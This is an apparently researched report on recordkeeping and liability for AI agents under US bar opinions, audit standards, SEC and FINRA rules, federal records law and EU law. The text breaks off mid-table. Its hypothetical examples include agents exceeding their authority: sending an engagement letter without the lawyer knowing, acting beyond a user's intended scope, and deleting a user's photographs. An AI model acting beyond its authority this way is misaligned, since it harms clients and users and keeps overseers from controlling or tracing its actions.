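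Oregon's opinion is narrower and addresses whether lawyers may use chatbots for marketing and taking on clients. It describes an agent with the goal "engage a person to become a client". The agent might send an engagement letter without telling the lawyer, and the recipient might reasonably conclude that she now has a lawyer. The opinion recommends that the software automatically notify a responsible lawyer so that the lawyer or trained staff can promptly review the conversation. That review requires a transcript, so the firm has to keep one for at least a short time.

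### Who or what the lawyer supervises

The state texts give different legal bases for supervising an agent. Alabama treats AI as a nonlawyer assistant, much like a paralegal. In a footnote, California places supervision of "technological agents" under the duty of competence in Rule 1.1, and it applies Rules 5.1 and 5.3 to the people who use AI. Oregon applies Rule 5.3 to the company that supplies the chatbot. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* notes that Oregon does not treat the agent itself as an assistant under Rule 5.3. That distinction is not strict, because the Oregon opinion also cites the rule when it recommends that a lawyer approve a chatbot's autonomous actions.

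Which approach a state takes affects what a firm would write down. If the agent is treated like a paralegal, the natural record is the instructions it was given and the review of its work. If the firm is supervising a supplier, it needs evidence that it checked the supplier's references, security policies and confidentiality terms, and those of other companies whose software is in the product. Under a duty of competence, the firm would want to show what its lawyers knew about the agent's abilities and faults. A firm that built its own agent from a freely available model would have almost nothing to put in a supplier file, but its lawyers would still need to understand the agent. The three approaches don't conflict, so a firm with offices in all three states can keep all three kinds of record.

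Other bars are still adding guidance. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, has one guideline on supervising "Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems" and another on "Systems Authorized to Act". Under a proposed Florida advisory opinion, agents would never take depositions or negotiate claims. A Florida Bar committee was due to vote on it in the second week of December, with a final vote likely in the spring (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). A New York City Bar committee would prefer a national framework within the Model Rules (Law360, *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*).

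### California's unfinished rule changes

California is also trying to address AI in its binding rules. In August 2025, the state's Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider doing so, and to consider further guidance on agents. The bar's ethics committee proposed short additions to the comments on six rules, summarised in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new comment to Rule 5.1 would require managers to make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI. The comment to Rule 5.3 would require lawyers to instruct and supervise their nonlawyer staff in using it.

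Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, complained in July that the draft never used the term "agentic AI". Stephens works for Steno, a company that sells services to litigators. He argues that a lawyer who checks only the agent's final document may miss errors in the steps that led to it, but that retracing every step saves no time. He also asks who counts as the supervising lawyer when an agent runs overnight.

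Stephens's argument relies partly on wording that the committee had already replaced. The March draft told lawyers to verify "any output" used for a client. The June version calls for professional judgment about all aspects of using the technology, including its inputs and outputs. This is more flexible, but it doesn't specify how much checking is enough. The guidance discusses agents at some length, though it is advice on the rules, not a rule. Stephens's dilemma also leaves out a middle course. A lawyer can test a sample of the agent's work, record the result and check more if the sample turns up errors. Opinion 512 already allows this, and auditors do it all the time.

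The amendments are not yet in force. A second round of comments closed on August 6, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists another that runs until January 12, 2027.

Starting January 1, 2027, a new California statute, SB 574, will prohibit lawyers from delegating "the practice of law" to generative AI. The text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), also requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify the AI's output and to tell the court when they have used AI for a document submitted there. A responsible lawyer must personally verify every citation in a court paper.

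Before the bill passed, Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) included the objection that nobody had defined "delegate". According to Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight thinks that AI may still help with research, drafting and evaluating documents if lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgment. On that reading, an agent can sort contracts, but a lawyer has to decide what they mean for the client. The provisions on lawyers' use of AI don't require a record of the verification, but a lawyer accused of skipping it will want one to show that it was done.

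### The test for an audit file

Auditors have much more specific rules. In the United States, auditors of listed companies must follow AS 1215, the documentation standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Many other countries use International Standard on Auditing 230 (ISA 230), and the UK has its own version.

Under both standards, an experienced auditor who has had no connection with the job must be able to understand from the file alone what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. She must also be able to see who did the work, who reviewed it and when. An auditor can explain an unclear note in conversation, but neither standard allows an oral explanation to replace a missing note.

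| | AS 1215 | ISA 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Names and dates | Who did the work and who reviewed it, with both dates | The same, plus the extent of the review |
| Deadline for completing the file | 14 days after the auditor allows the company to use the audit report | Ordinarily 60 days after the date of the report |
| Changes after that | No deletions; each addition needs a date, a name and a reason | No deletions before the retention period ends; each change needs a reason, a date and the names of those who made and reviewed it |
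| Retention period | Seven years | Ordinarily at least five years |

The PCAOB's deadline used to be 45 days. The shorter deadline applied first to the largest firms, and it applies to the rest for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. It leaves less time to improve the record, and under the rule on additions, an honest late note can be recognized as late.

Regulators enforce these rules. In 2022, KPMG's UK firm received a £14.4 million fine because staff had misled inspectors about two audits, including one of the construction company Carillion. During the inspections, staff had created documents, including meeting minutes, and presented them as part of the original audit work. A hash of the closed file, held by someone outside KPMG, would have exposed the new documents.

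### Guidance on AI in audits

The UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, published guidance on AI in June 2025. The guidance gives an example of an AI tool used in an audit and sets out the documentation the regulator expects for such tools. A review published at the same time, of how the six largest UK firms approve automated tools, found that the firms generally did not measure how the tools affected audit quality. An audit file from one of these firms might therefore show that the team used an approved tool, but not how often the tool is wrong.

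The PCAOB has amended its standards to cover "technology-assisted analysis", the use of software to examine electronic information. The amendments apply to fiscal years that begin on or after December 15, 2025. They aren't specific to AI, but if an auditor uses any software to pick out items for further investigation, she has to determine whether those items point to a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls. So if an AI agent lists suspicious contracts, the auditor has to investigate them, and the audit file has to show what people did with the list.

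### One agent, 400 contracts, two files

Suppose a software company is up for sale. The buyer's law firm and the company's auditor each give the same agent the same 400 customer contracts and ask which ones let the customer cancel and get a refund. The law firm wants to tell the buyer how secure the company's income is, and the auditor wants to know whether the company has recorded revenue that it may have to refund.

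The agent flags 36 contracts. At each firm, a junior reads those 36 and a random 60 of the other 364. The sample contains no contract that the agent should have flagged, and a partner reviews the work. Here is what each file would contain if the law firm followed Alabama's recommendations and the auditors followed AS 1215:

| Subject | Law firm's file | Audit file |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The question put to the agent, and a written limit: it may read the contracts but not email customers | The purpose of the test, and the part of the accounts that it supports |
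| The contracts | Not on Alabama's list, but the firm would be wise to keep an index | A list that identifies what the team inspected, with copies or abstracts of significant contracts |
| The agent | The tool and the date | Enough about the tool, its version and its instructions for an outsider to understand the test |
| The result | The agent's output | The 36 contracts, and what the team concluded about each |
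| The check | The verification steps | Which 60 contracts the junior read, how the team chose them and what she found |
| The people | The checkpoint and the partner's sign-off | The junior's and the partner's names, with the dates of the work and the review |
| Closing the file | No deadline | 14 days after the report's release, then additions only |

A law firm in California or Oregon could keep much less than this without departing from its bar's text on AI.

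The details of the sample deserve a place in both files because "we checked a sample" could describe 60 contracts chosen at random or the first five in the folder. Even a good sample leaves some doubt. Suppose the agent had actually missed ten contracts. The sample is clean only if all ten are among the 304 that the junior didn't read, and the chance of that is

(304 × 303 × … × 295) ÷ (364 × 363 × … × 355) ≈ 0.16,

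or about one in six. A clean sample of 60 makes it unlikely that the agent missed dozens of contracts, but it could easily have missed a few.

AS 1215 requires the audit file to show who performed the work, but it wasn't written with AI agents in mind. Entering "the agent" would be a mistake, because a reader needs a person who can answer questions. It is better to name the junior who ran the agent and record the tool separately.

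The auditors also have to ask whether the set of 400 contracts is complete. If the company left out its most awkward contracts, the agent can't flag them. The auditors can look for missing contracts by checking the set against customers' payments. The buyer's lawyers are more likely to rely on the seller's list and say so in their report, which is reasonable only if the buyer understands that the list may be incomplete.

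Neither profession's rules clearly require the agent's full trace. ISA 230 lets auditors leave out superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking, and much of an agent's written reasoning could count as either. But a team might run the agent twice and find that only the first run flags contract 212. If refunds are a significant issue in the audit, AS 1215 requires the file to include information the auditor has identified as inconsistent with the final conclusion. The first result then belongs in the file, with an explanation of why the team preferred the second. The team can't include that result if the software has overwritten it, so somebody has to check before the audit begins that the software keeps earlier runs.

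### How the file affects a malpractice claim

Two years after the sale, the customer with contract 212 cancels and collects a $2 million refund. The agent had not flagged the contract, and it wasn't among the 60 in the sample. The buyer sues its law firm.

The lawyers breached their duty only if they failed to take reasonable care, so the agent's error alone doesn't show a breach. If the file shows the sample, the result and the date, the firm can argue that it did what Opinion 512 describes. An expert witness for the buyer might reply that a careful lawyer would have read the largest contracts herself, whatever the sample showed. That argument would be strong if contract 212 was one of the company's biggest. The firm may still lose, but the file lets the court consider a specific decision.

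A full file can also prove the buyer's case. Suppose the junior had found 3 missed contracts among the 60, which suggests about 18 among the 364. A careful partner would have ordered more checks. If the partner signed the same afternoon and nobody read another contract, the buyer needs little else to show a breach.

If the firm has no record of a check, its lawyers can still testify that they made one, and a jury may believe them. But under Federal Rule of Evidence 803(7), a party can use the absence of an entry to prove that something didn't happen, if the business regularly kept records of that kind. A missing record is therefore worse for a firm that logs every check than for one that logs none. It is also usually worse for an auditor than for a lawyer, because audit standards require the record.

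This gives lawyers a reason to be wary of ambitious recordkeeping policies. If a firm's policy promises that a partner will record a review of every agent output, but partners do so only half the time, the policy helps the claimant. Having no policy is also risky, because Alabama and California both tell firms to have one. A modest policy that people follow is probably the best protection.

In a civil claim, a violation of the Model Rules may be evidence of a breach of duty, but the introduction to the rules says it creates no presumption of one. Alabama's best practices should carry less weight than a rule, and a bar opinion from another state still less. For auditors, failing to document the work is separate from failing to do it. If the auditors read contract 212, understood it and forgot to write this down, they have broken AS 1215, but the omission didn't cause anyone's loss. A claimant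 has to persuade the court that the auditors didn't do the work, as well as that they didn't document it. A civil court can accept the auditor's word alone that the work was done, although an inspector would not.

In most US states, a client can ask for most of her lawyer's file without suing, but an auditor's working papers generally belong to the auditor, so a client may need discovery to get them. Law firms should consider this when they decide where to store an agent's output. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article by the legal software company Filevine, recommends saving the agent's reasoning log for high-stakes tasks in the client's permanent file, so that the firm can prove how the AI reached its conclusion. The log can show what the agent reported at the time, but it can't prove how the agent reached its conclusion, because written reasoning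 may omit what influenced the result. If the log for contract 212 reads "side letter is a poor scan, could not read refund terms", the buyer will want to know why nobody at the firm opened the side letter.

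## When a prompt is a business record: US brokers and federal agencies

Lawyers and auditors can mostly decide whether to keep an agent's full trace. US securities brokers and federal agencies have less freedom because retention laws specify what they must keep and for how long. Those laws are older than AI agents, so whether they cover a prompt or a tool call depends on definitions that officials wrote for letters, order tickets and emails.

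### What a broker has to keep

Suppose the florist has a brokerage account and needs $30,000 to repay her brother. She emails her adviser at the brokerage firm, who tells an AI agent to raise the money. The agent looks up her holdings, drafts an order to sell one fund, abandons it, sells another fund and emails her a confirmation.

Two rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, apply to the firm. Rule 17a-3 lists the records it must create. Rule 17a-4 (current text in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) sets how long the firm must keep them and adds other documents that it must keep if it has them.

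| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| The firm's daily record of trades, and the florist's account ledger | Six years |
| The order ticket for the sale | Three years |
| Her email, the agent's confirmation, and any approval of that confirmation | Three years |
| Any document that lets the adviser trade without asking her | Three years |
| The terms on which she opened the account | Six years after it closes |
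| The firm's supervision manual | Three years after the firm stops using it |

The rule covers the agent's email to the florist because it applies to communications that the firm sends, whoever or whatever wrote them. The firm also needs a ticket for an order that never goes through. It would be risky to keep the only copy of an order in a harness that drops rejected tool calls from its record, as SWE-agent did.

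Under one provision, brokers must keep for 18 months any report produced to check customer accounts for unusual activity, or be able to reproduce it on request. If a firm can't reproduce a report because it has changed its system, it must be able to supply the settings used to produce the original. An AI agent might flag different accounts each time it runs, even with the same settings, so a firm that uses one for this work would be wise to save the report itself.

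### Is a prompt a communication?

The adviser's instruction to the agent is harder to classify. Rule 17a-4 covers communications that the firm sends or receives, including internal ones, "relating to its business as such". *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, neither the SEC nor the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises brokers under the SEC, had said whether a prompt or its output qualifies. The disagreement is about whether a prompt is more like an internet search, which firms have not had to keep, or a message to a colleague, which they have had to keep.

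The comparison with a search works well for a question like "what does this fund yield?" but badly for an instruction like "raise $30,000 for the florist by Friday". An adviser would once have emailed that instruction to an assistant, and the firm would have kept the email for three years. However, the SEC was probably thinking of messages between people when it wrote the rule, not instructions to a program. It could reasonably treat questions and instructions differently, but many prompts contain both.

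Saurack reports that firms are moving towards treating AI interactions as records, and suggests doing so by default when the interactions involve customer information. That is sensible for an adviser's prompts, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls from one prompt, and "AI interactions" could mean the prompt alone or all of the calls.

The SEC may clarify or remove the "business as such" test. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) found two recordkeeping proposals on the agency's agenda for October, one of which is intended to do this. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, wants the SEC to narrow the range of messages that firms must keep. In *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), it complains of "massive over-retention" and high costs. Its evidence comes from what it calls small informal surveys, and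 the firms surveyed would save money under a looser rule, so the figures warrant some caution. Removing the test could also widen the rule if the SEC didn't replace it with something narrower.

### Unalterable storage or a history of changes

Until 2023, a broker that kept electronic records had to store them in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC adopted an alternative in October 2022, and firms had to comply with the amended rule from May 2023. SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that a firm may now use an ordinary business system if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail for each record. The trail has to include:

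- every change to the record or deletion of any part of it;
- the date and time of each action that creates, changes or deletes it;
- "if applicable", the identity of the individual who did so;
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and reliable, and to recreate the original after a change or deletion.

This kind of audit trail is the history of a document, which is narrower than what a dispute usually requires. If the agent writes "client needs $30,000 by Friday" in the florist's file and later changes "Friday" to "month end", the trail must preserve both versions and the time of the change. It doesn't have to record why the agent made the change or which email it had read.

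The rule also requires the system to check automatically that it stores records completely and accurately. Neither that check nor unalterable storage can reveal a tool call that the harness never sent to the system, and a hash chain cannot either.

If a broker keeps required records on an AI provider's servers, the provider must file a written promise with the SEC to let officials examine them and to supply copies. Since the amendments, a cloud company can file a less demanding promise if the broker can reach the records without the company's help. A provider that had to decrypt the logs or send them over on request wouldn't qualify. SIFMA wants the SEC to drop the filing requirement altogether.

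### Who is the "individual" when an agent edits a record?

The definitions that accompany the electronic storage requirements don't include "individual", which in ordinary legal usage means a human being. A federal appeals court read the word that way in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), when it held that an AI system could not be an inventor under patent law. If the word has the same meaning in the SEC's rule, the firm could handle the entry for the florist's file in at least two ways. It could leave the name blank, on the theory that "if applicable" excuses the omission when no person made the edit. Or it could name the adviser, who started the agent and may never have seen the note.

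Leaving the entry blank hides the person responsible for the change, while entering only the adviser's name suggests that he typed it. The fourth item on the list offers a better reading, since a reader can hardly judge a record's reliability without knowing that software wrote it. The firm should therefore record the agent and its version alongside the person responsible for it.

The rules on order tickets offer a partial model for recording who handled an order. Under Rule 17a-3, as reprinted by the State of Nebraska, a ticket may name only the employee responsible for the account if the system that generates it can't accept another name. The firm must then be able to produce a separate record that identifies every other person who entered or accepted the order. But an AI agent isn't a person, so a firm could meet the literal requirement with two records that both leave out the agent.

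Saurack describes 134 "digital employees" at the bank BNY, each with its own login and a human manager responsible for its training and quality control. An audit trail entry under one of these logins would identify the software, and a staff list could identify the manager. The bank would still need a recorded approval to show that the manager had looked at a particular change.

### What FINRA has told brokers about agents

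FINRA first discussed the risks of agents in its 2026 oversight report, released in December 2025. The relevant part, FINRA's *GenAI*, warns that agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority" and that long chains of steps can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, and where to require human oversight. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when.

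These are suggestions that FINRA says firms "may wish to consider", which is much weaker than an order to keep a log. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a follow-up post from January 2026 by Ruppert, a FINRA executive, lists agents that firms are beginning to explore, including some that execute trades. The post states that it creates no new legal requirements.

FINRA's 2027 report, published on December 7, 2026, was more specific. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), the suggested practices now include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes. The agent that sold the florist's fund would not meet that last suggestion. A quarter of FINRA's member firms have told it that they use generative AI, double the share a year earlier.

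The SEC has done less on this point. Its 2027 examination priorities cover "super intelligence" threats (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*), but they don't change what Rule 17a-4 requires.

A firm that ignored FINRA's suggestions could still face discipline under FINRA Rule 3110, a binding rule that requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. If an agent sold the wrong fund for 50 clients and the firm couldn't find out why, FINRA could argue that the system was unreasonable and would probably cite its own reports as evidence that the firm had been warned.

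### What missing messages have cost

For several years, the SEC pursued firms that kept no copies of the business messages their staff sent by text or on apps such as WhatsApp. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay $125 million and admitted failing to keep such messages. SIFMA puts the penalties across all of the SEC's cases at more than $2.2 billion (FindKnowDo, *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*). The SEC didn't have to prove that any client had lost money, because failing to keep a required record is itself a violation.

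The total shows how expensive a gap in the records can be, but it is a poor guide to what a missing prompt would cost, because those cases concerned messages between people, which the rule clearly covers. They are more relevant to an agent that texts clients through an app the firm doesn't archive. In *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the law firm Debevoise sees a related risk in what it calls "off-channel GenAI usage". An adviser who pastes the florist's email into his personal chatbot account leaves the firm with no record of what he asked or what the chatbot answered.

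### When a federal employee's prompt is a record

Suppose a flood damages the florist's shop and she applies to a federal agency for a disaster loan. A loan officer has an AI agent compare her application with the agency's criteria. The agent recommends refusal, and the officer refuses the loan.

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions, but not everything an employee writes is a record. Information counts as a record only if the agency made or received it in the course of public business and preserved it, or has reason to preserve it, as evidence of what the agency did or for its content.

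In August 2026, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* applied the definition of a federal record to AI. Using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. A prompt is likely to be a record if somebody saves it in an agency system and either circulates it to colleagues or uses it for official purposes beyond personal convenience. If an answer stays on ChatGPT's or Claude's servers and nobody downloads or captures it for official use, the agency hasn't necessarily "received" it.

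The memo treats audit trails similarly. In one example, an employee leaves the logging feature on while she explores topics for a white paper, then chooses a different subject and never uses the results. Her log is probably not a record. In another, a security department captures an employee's log to investigate possible misuse, and that log becomes part of the case file, even if its entries are identical to those in the first log.

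The Archives lists reliance on material in decision-making, and saving it in an agency system, among the signs of a record. The loan officer relied on the agent's recommendation, but if he read it on the screen, refused the loan and saved only his letter, the second sign is missing. The better view is that the recommendation was "appropriate for preservation" and he should have saved it, because the Archives also requires agencies' policies to protect the rights of people affected by a decision. But each agency is mainly responsible for that judgement, and an official who wants fewer records could defend a different answer.

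An agency can't destroy a federal record without a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Some schedules let it destroy a record as soon as the record is no longer useful, provided the agency needs it for less than 180 days and doesn't need it to meet legal or financial obligations. A record used to create a later one can be destroyed once the later one exists. Otherwise, the retention period depends on the kind of record produced, so an email written with AI follows the schedule for emails.

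### The objection to a narrow reading

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) object in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that create no records of their AI interactions "insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". The florist's refusal letter might say only that she didn't meet the criteria. If the officer had asked the agent to "find a reason to refuse", the prompt would be the best evidence of what went wrong.

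In Reason's *Are the Government's Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026), the media lawyer Steve Zansberg describes how reporters used Washington State's records law to obtain city workers' ChatGPT conversations. They reported alleged bid-rigging and found that half of a mayor's letter seeking funds for a Native American tribe came word for word from ChatGPT. Guidance from Washington's King County treats prompts and results as public records if they relate to county business.

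The Archives has a reasonable case for a narrower test. Government AI deals had over 3.4 million users in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If each user wrote ten prompts per working day, they would produce 34 million prompts daily, most of them no more important than rough notes. But a test that depends partly on whether someone saved the prompt gives too much control to a person with something to hide. Reliance alone would be a better test, but it would help only if the schedules changed too. Otherwise, an agency could call the loan officer's prompt a record and delete it as soon as the letter existed.

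The public may not see a prompt even if an agency keeps it, because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has its own test for agency records and has exemptions. Harper, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, reports that the housing department withheld over 100 documents about the use of AI to pick regulations to change or eliminate. The department claimed that prompts were part of its protected internal deliberations. As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on how FOIA applies to officials' conversations with chatbots.

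### How the two systems differ

| | Brokers | Federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The record is on the SEC's list, or is a communication about the firm's business | The agency made or received it in public business, and it is worth keeping as evidence |
| Period | Usually three or six years | Set by the schedule for that type of record; sometimes only until the next version exists |
| Form | Unalterable storage, or an audit trail that can recreate the original | The AI memo sets no particular format |
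| Enforcement | SEC and FINRA examinations, with fines | Mainly the Archives and the Attorney General, who can seek to recover records; limited private lawsuits |

A broker has to keep an email about the florist's account even if nobody reads it. At an agency, the same email might not be a record until someone acts on it. The broker also risks much more, because the Archives can't fine an agency. Outside groups can challenge an agency's recordkeeping policies in court, but they generally can't sue over one employee's decision to delete a file. American Oversight (2025) brought a policy challenge, alleging that the Department of Government Efficiency used Signal and Google Docs without adequate policies for preserving records.

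### Tool calls that could fall outside both

An agent's intermediate steps don't fit well into either system. The answers below are the most likely under the current texts, but regulators or courts could decide otherwise.

| Step | At the broker | At the loan agency |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests the florist's data from an internal database | Probably not a communication | Probably not a record unless someone captures and uses it |
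| The database returns a partial list | The firm keeps the full account record, but probably needn't keep the list as the agent saw it | The same |
| The agent drafts an order or letter and abandons it | Probably outside the rule if the agent never submits or sends it | Not a record, or one that the agency can soon delete |
| The agent asks a second agent for advice | Unsettled | Probably outside unless an official relies on the advice |
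| The agent submits the order, or the officer sends the letter | A required record | A federal record |

Suppose the florist had 14 holdings, including a cash fund that she could have sold without owing tax. The database timed out and sent the agent only the first ten, which left out the cash fund, so the agent sold a stock fund and left her with a tax bill. The broker could comply fully with Rule 17a-4 and produce a complete order ticket, her email and a ledger that lists the cash fund, but it might have no record that the list sent to the agent left out that fund. Once she threatened to sue, the broker would have a duty to preserve the list of ten, but only if the harness had saved it and nobody had deleted it by then.

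## The European Union's logging duty and product liability presumptions

Whether a harness saves the list it gave to an agent is a design choice, and the EU has started to regulate that choice for some AI systems. Its AI Act will require the makers of certain systems to build in logging. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, a court may presume that a product was defective if its maker withholds records during a lawsuit. If the florist and her accountant worked in Lyon, neither law would help her much with the tax return, but both could apply to other agents they use.

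### Which agents are high-risk

The AI Act's logging duty covers only "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, in fields that include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Annex I lists the product laws, which cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

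Neither list includes agents that prepare tax returns, review contracts for a buyer's lawyers, or pick out invoices for an auditor. Annex III's entry on justice covers AI that helps a judge research the facts and the law, but not AI that helps one side's lawyer.

Some systems in the listed fields aren't high-risk, as Lewis Silkin points out in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts incoming documents by type. The provider must document this assessment before selling the system, and regulators can ask for it. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

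The accountant could still come under the Act if he used the same agent to rank applicants for a job at his practice, which is an Annex III use. If the supplier sold the agent as a bookkeeping tool, he would have changed its intended purpose, and the Act would treat him as the provider of a high-risk system. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the original supplier must give a new provider the technical documentation, the known faults and the access he needs. But the supplier doesn't have to give him any of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will probably put this in their terms, which would leave a three-person practice responsible for the logging design of software it can't change.

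### What Articles 12, 19 and 26 require

The Act calls the operator a "deployer". It divides the work on logs like this:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, as designer | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

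activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* both require logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions with their own governance rules keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

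Because the duty covers only logs "under their control", responsibility for keeping a record can be divided. If the provider's servers hold the trace of the ranking and the accountant's own system holds his approval, the provider and the accountant each have to keep only their own part. An investigator would need to obtain both parts before the earlier deletion date.

A rejected applicant may also take much longer than six months to complain. In France, she has five years from discovering discrimination to sue. She could argue that six months is too short to be "appropriate" for a recruitment tool, since logs deleted that early are of little use for checking whether the tool was fair. The accountant would answer that the logs exist for monitoring, which he can do within weeks. No court has decided this yet.

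His answer has some support in the text. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying situations in which the system may become risky or change substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The list does not include settling disputes with clients or applicants.

Article 12 also leaves the contents of the log almost entirely open. It sets minimum fields for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a list of suspects. Those logs must show:

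- when each use started and ended;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input that produced a match;
- the people who verified the result.

The last item is unusual because it names the reviewer. No such list applies to an agent that ranks job applicants. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent people to oversee the agent, but Article 12 does not require the log to name them.

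For everything else, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, and it prescribes no file format. Zhao also complains that Article 12 doesn't identify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. A provider might therefore log start times, errors and software versions but not the CVs the agent received. That would be a weak reading of the duty, since nobody could spot biased rankings from such a log, and discrimination is one of the risks the Act is meant to control. But a provider could defend it until a regulator or a standard specifies more precisely what to log.

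### The new dates and the missing standards

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. An amendment to Article 113, which took effect on 27 July 2026, set these dates. They replace the original date of 2 August 2026, which many web pages still give. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

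Its stated reasons include the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the Act. The standards could specify the log fields that Article 12 leaves out. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. In July 2026, those standards were still unpublished, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). In October, Zhao described standards bodies as still drafting their guidance on logging. The international project, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging by AI systems. Publication by ISO alone would not create the presumption, because the EU would still have to cite a European version.

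Even then, the presumption would cover only the system's design. A provider could follow the standard exactly and still have a log that is missing one rejected tool call.

If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only after a significant change in its design. An agent's maker may replace the underlying model twice a year, and a new model seems to be a significant change if it alters how the agent ranks people. But the amendment gives no example involving a model update, so providers will probably dispute this. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

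The amendment also allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to order a company it supervises to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance. The office supervises most AI systems whose maker also makes the general-purpose model inside them, or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. A retention order could interrupt a 30-day deletion schedule, much as the New York court's order did for ChatGPT, and a company that ignores it risks a fine.

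### How the Product Liability Directive uses missing evidence

The AI Act gives nobody a claim for damages, but the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim damages from manufacturers for harm caused by defective products, whether or not the manufacturers were careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give the date as 9 December, as the original version did, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May.

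Software, including software that runs in the cloud, counts as a product under the Directive, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

Under Article 9, if a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the manufacturer to present the material in an understandable way. In the text from the Council of the European Union, the recitals, which explain the articles, extend disclosure to documents that the manufacturer has to create by compiling or classifying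 what it already has. A claimant could therefore ask for a readable table of an agent's actions on her account instead of 40,000 lines of raw log.

Article 9 also lets the manufacturer request relevant records from the claimant's computer if it shows that it needs them. Taylor Wessing's *Product liability directive* notes that companies in England and Ireland have long been used to heavy disclosure, while many EU countries have had very limited disclosure rules. For a software company sued in one of the countries with limited rules, Article 9 may be a bigger change than the directive's inclusion of software.

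Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. The court presumes a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court also presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that typically goes with that defect. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The Council of the European Union gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to use this rule. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

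### A software maker without its agent's logs

Suppose the florist buys an agent, released in 2027, that tidies up home computers. She asks it to remove duplicates from her family photographs, and 6,000 pictures disappear overnight, including originals. She has no backup, and a recovery firm charges her €1,800 to get most of them back. The firm's report shows that a program running under the agent's account deleted the files at 2:14 a.m.

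She sues the maker. Her instruction, her invoice and the report make the claim plausible, so the court orders the maker to disclose the agent's log for that night. The maker replies that it can't. The effect of that answer depends on why:

| Reason for the missing log | Likely effect on her case |
|---|---|
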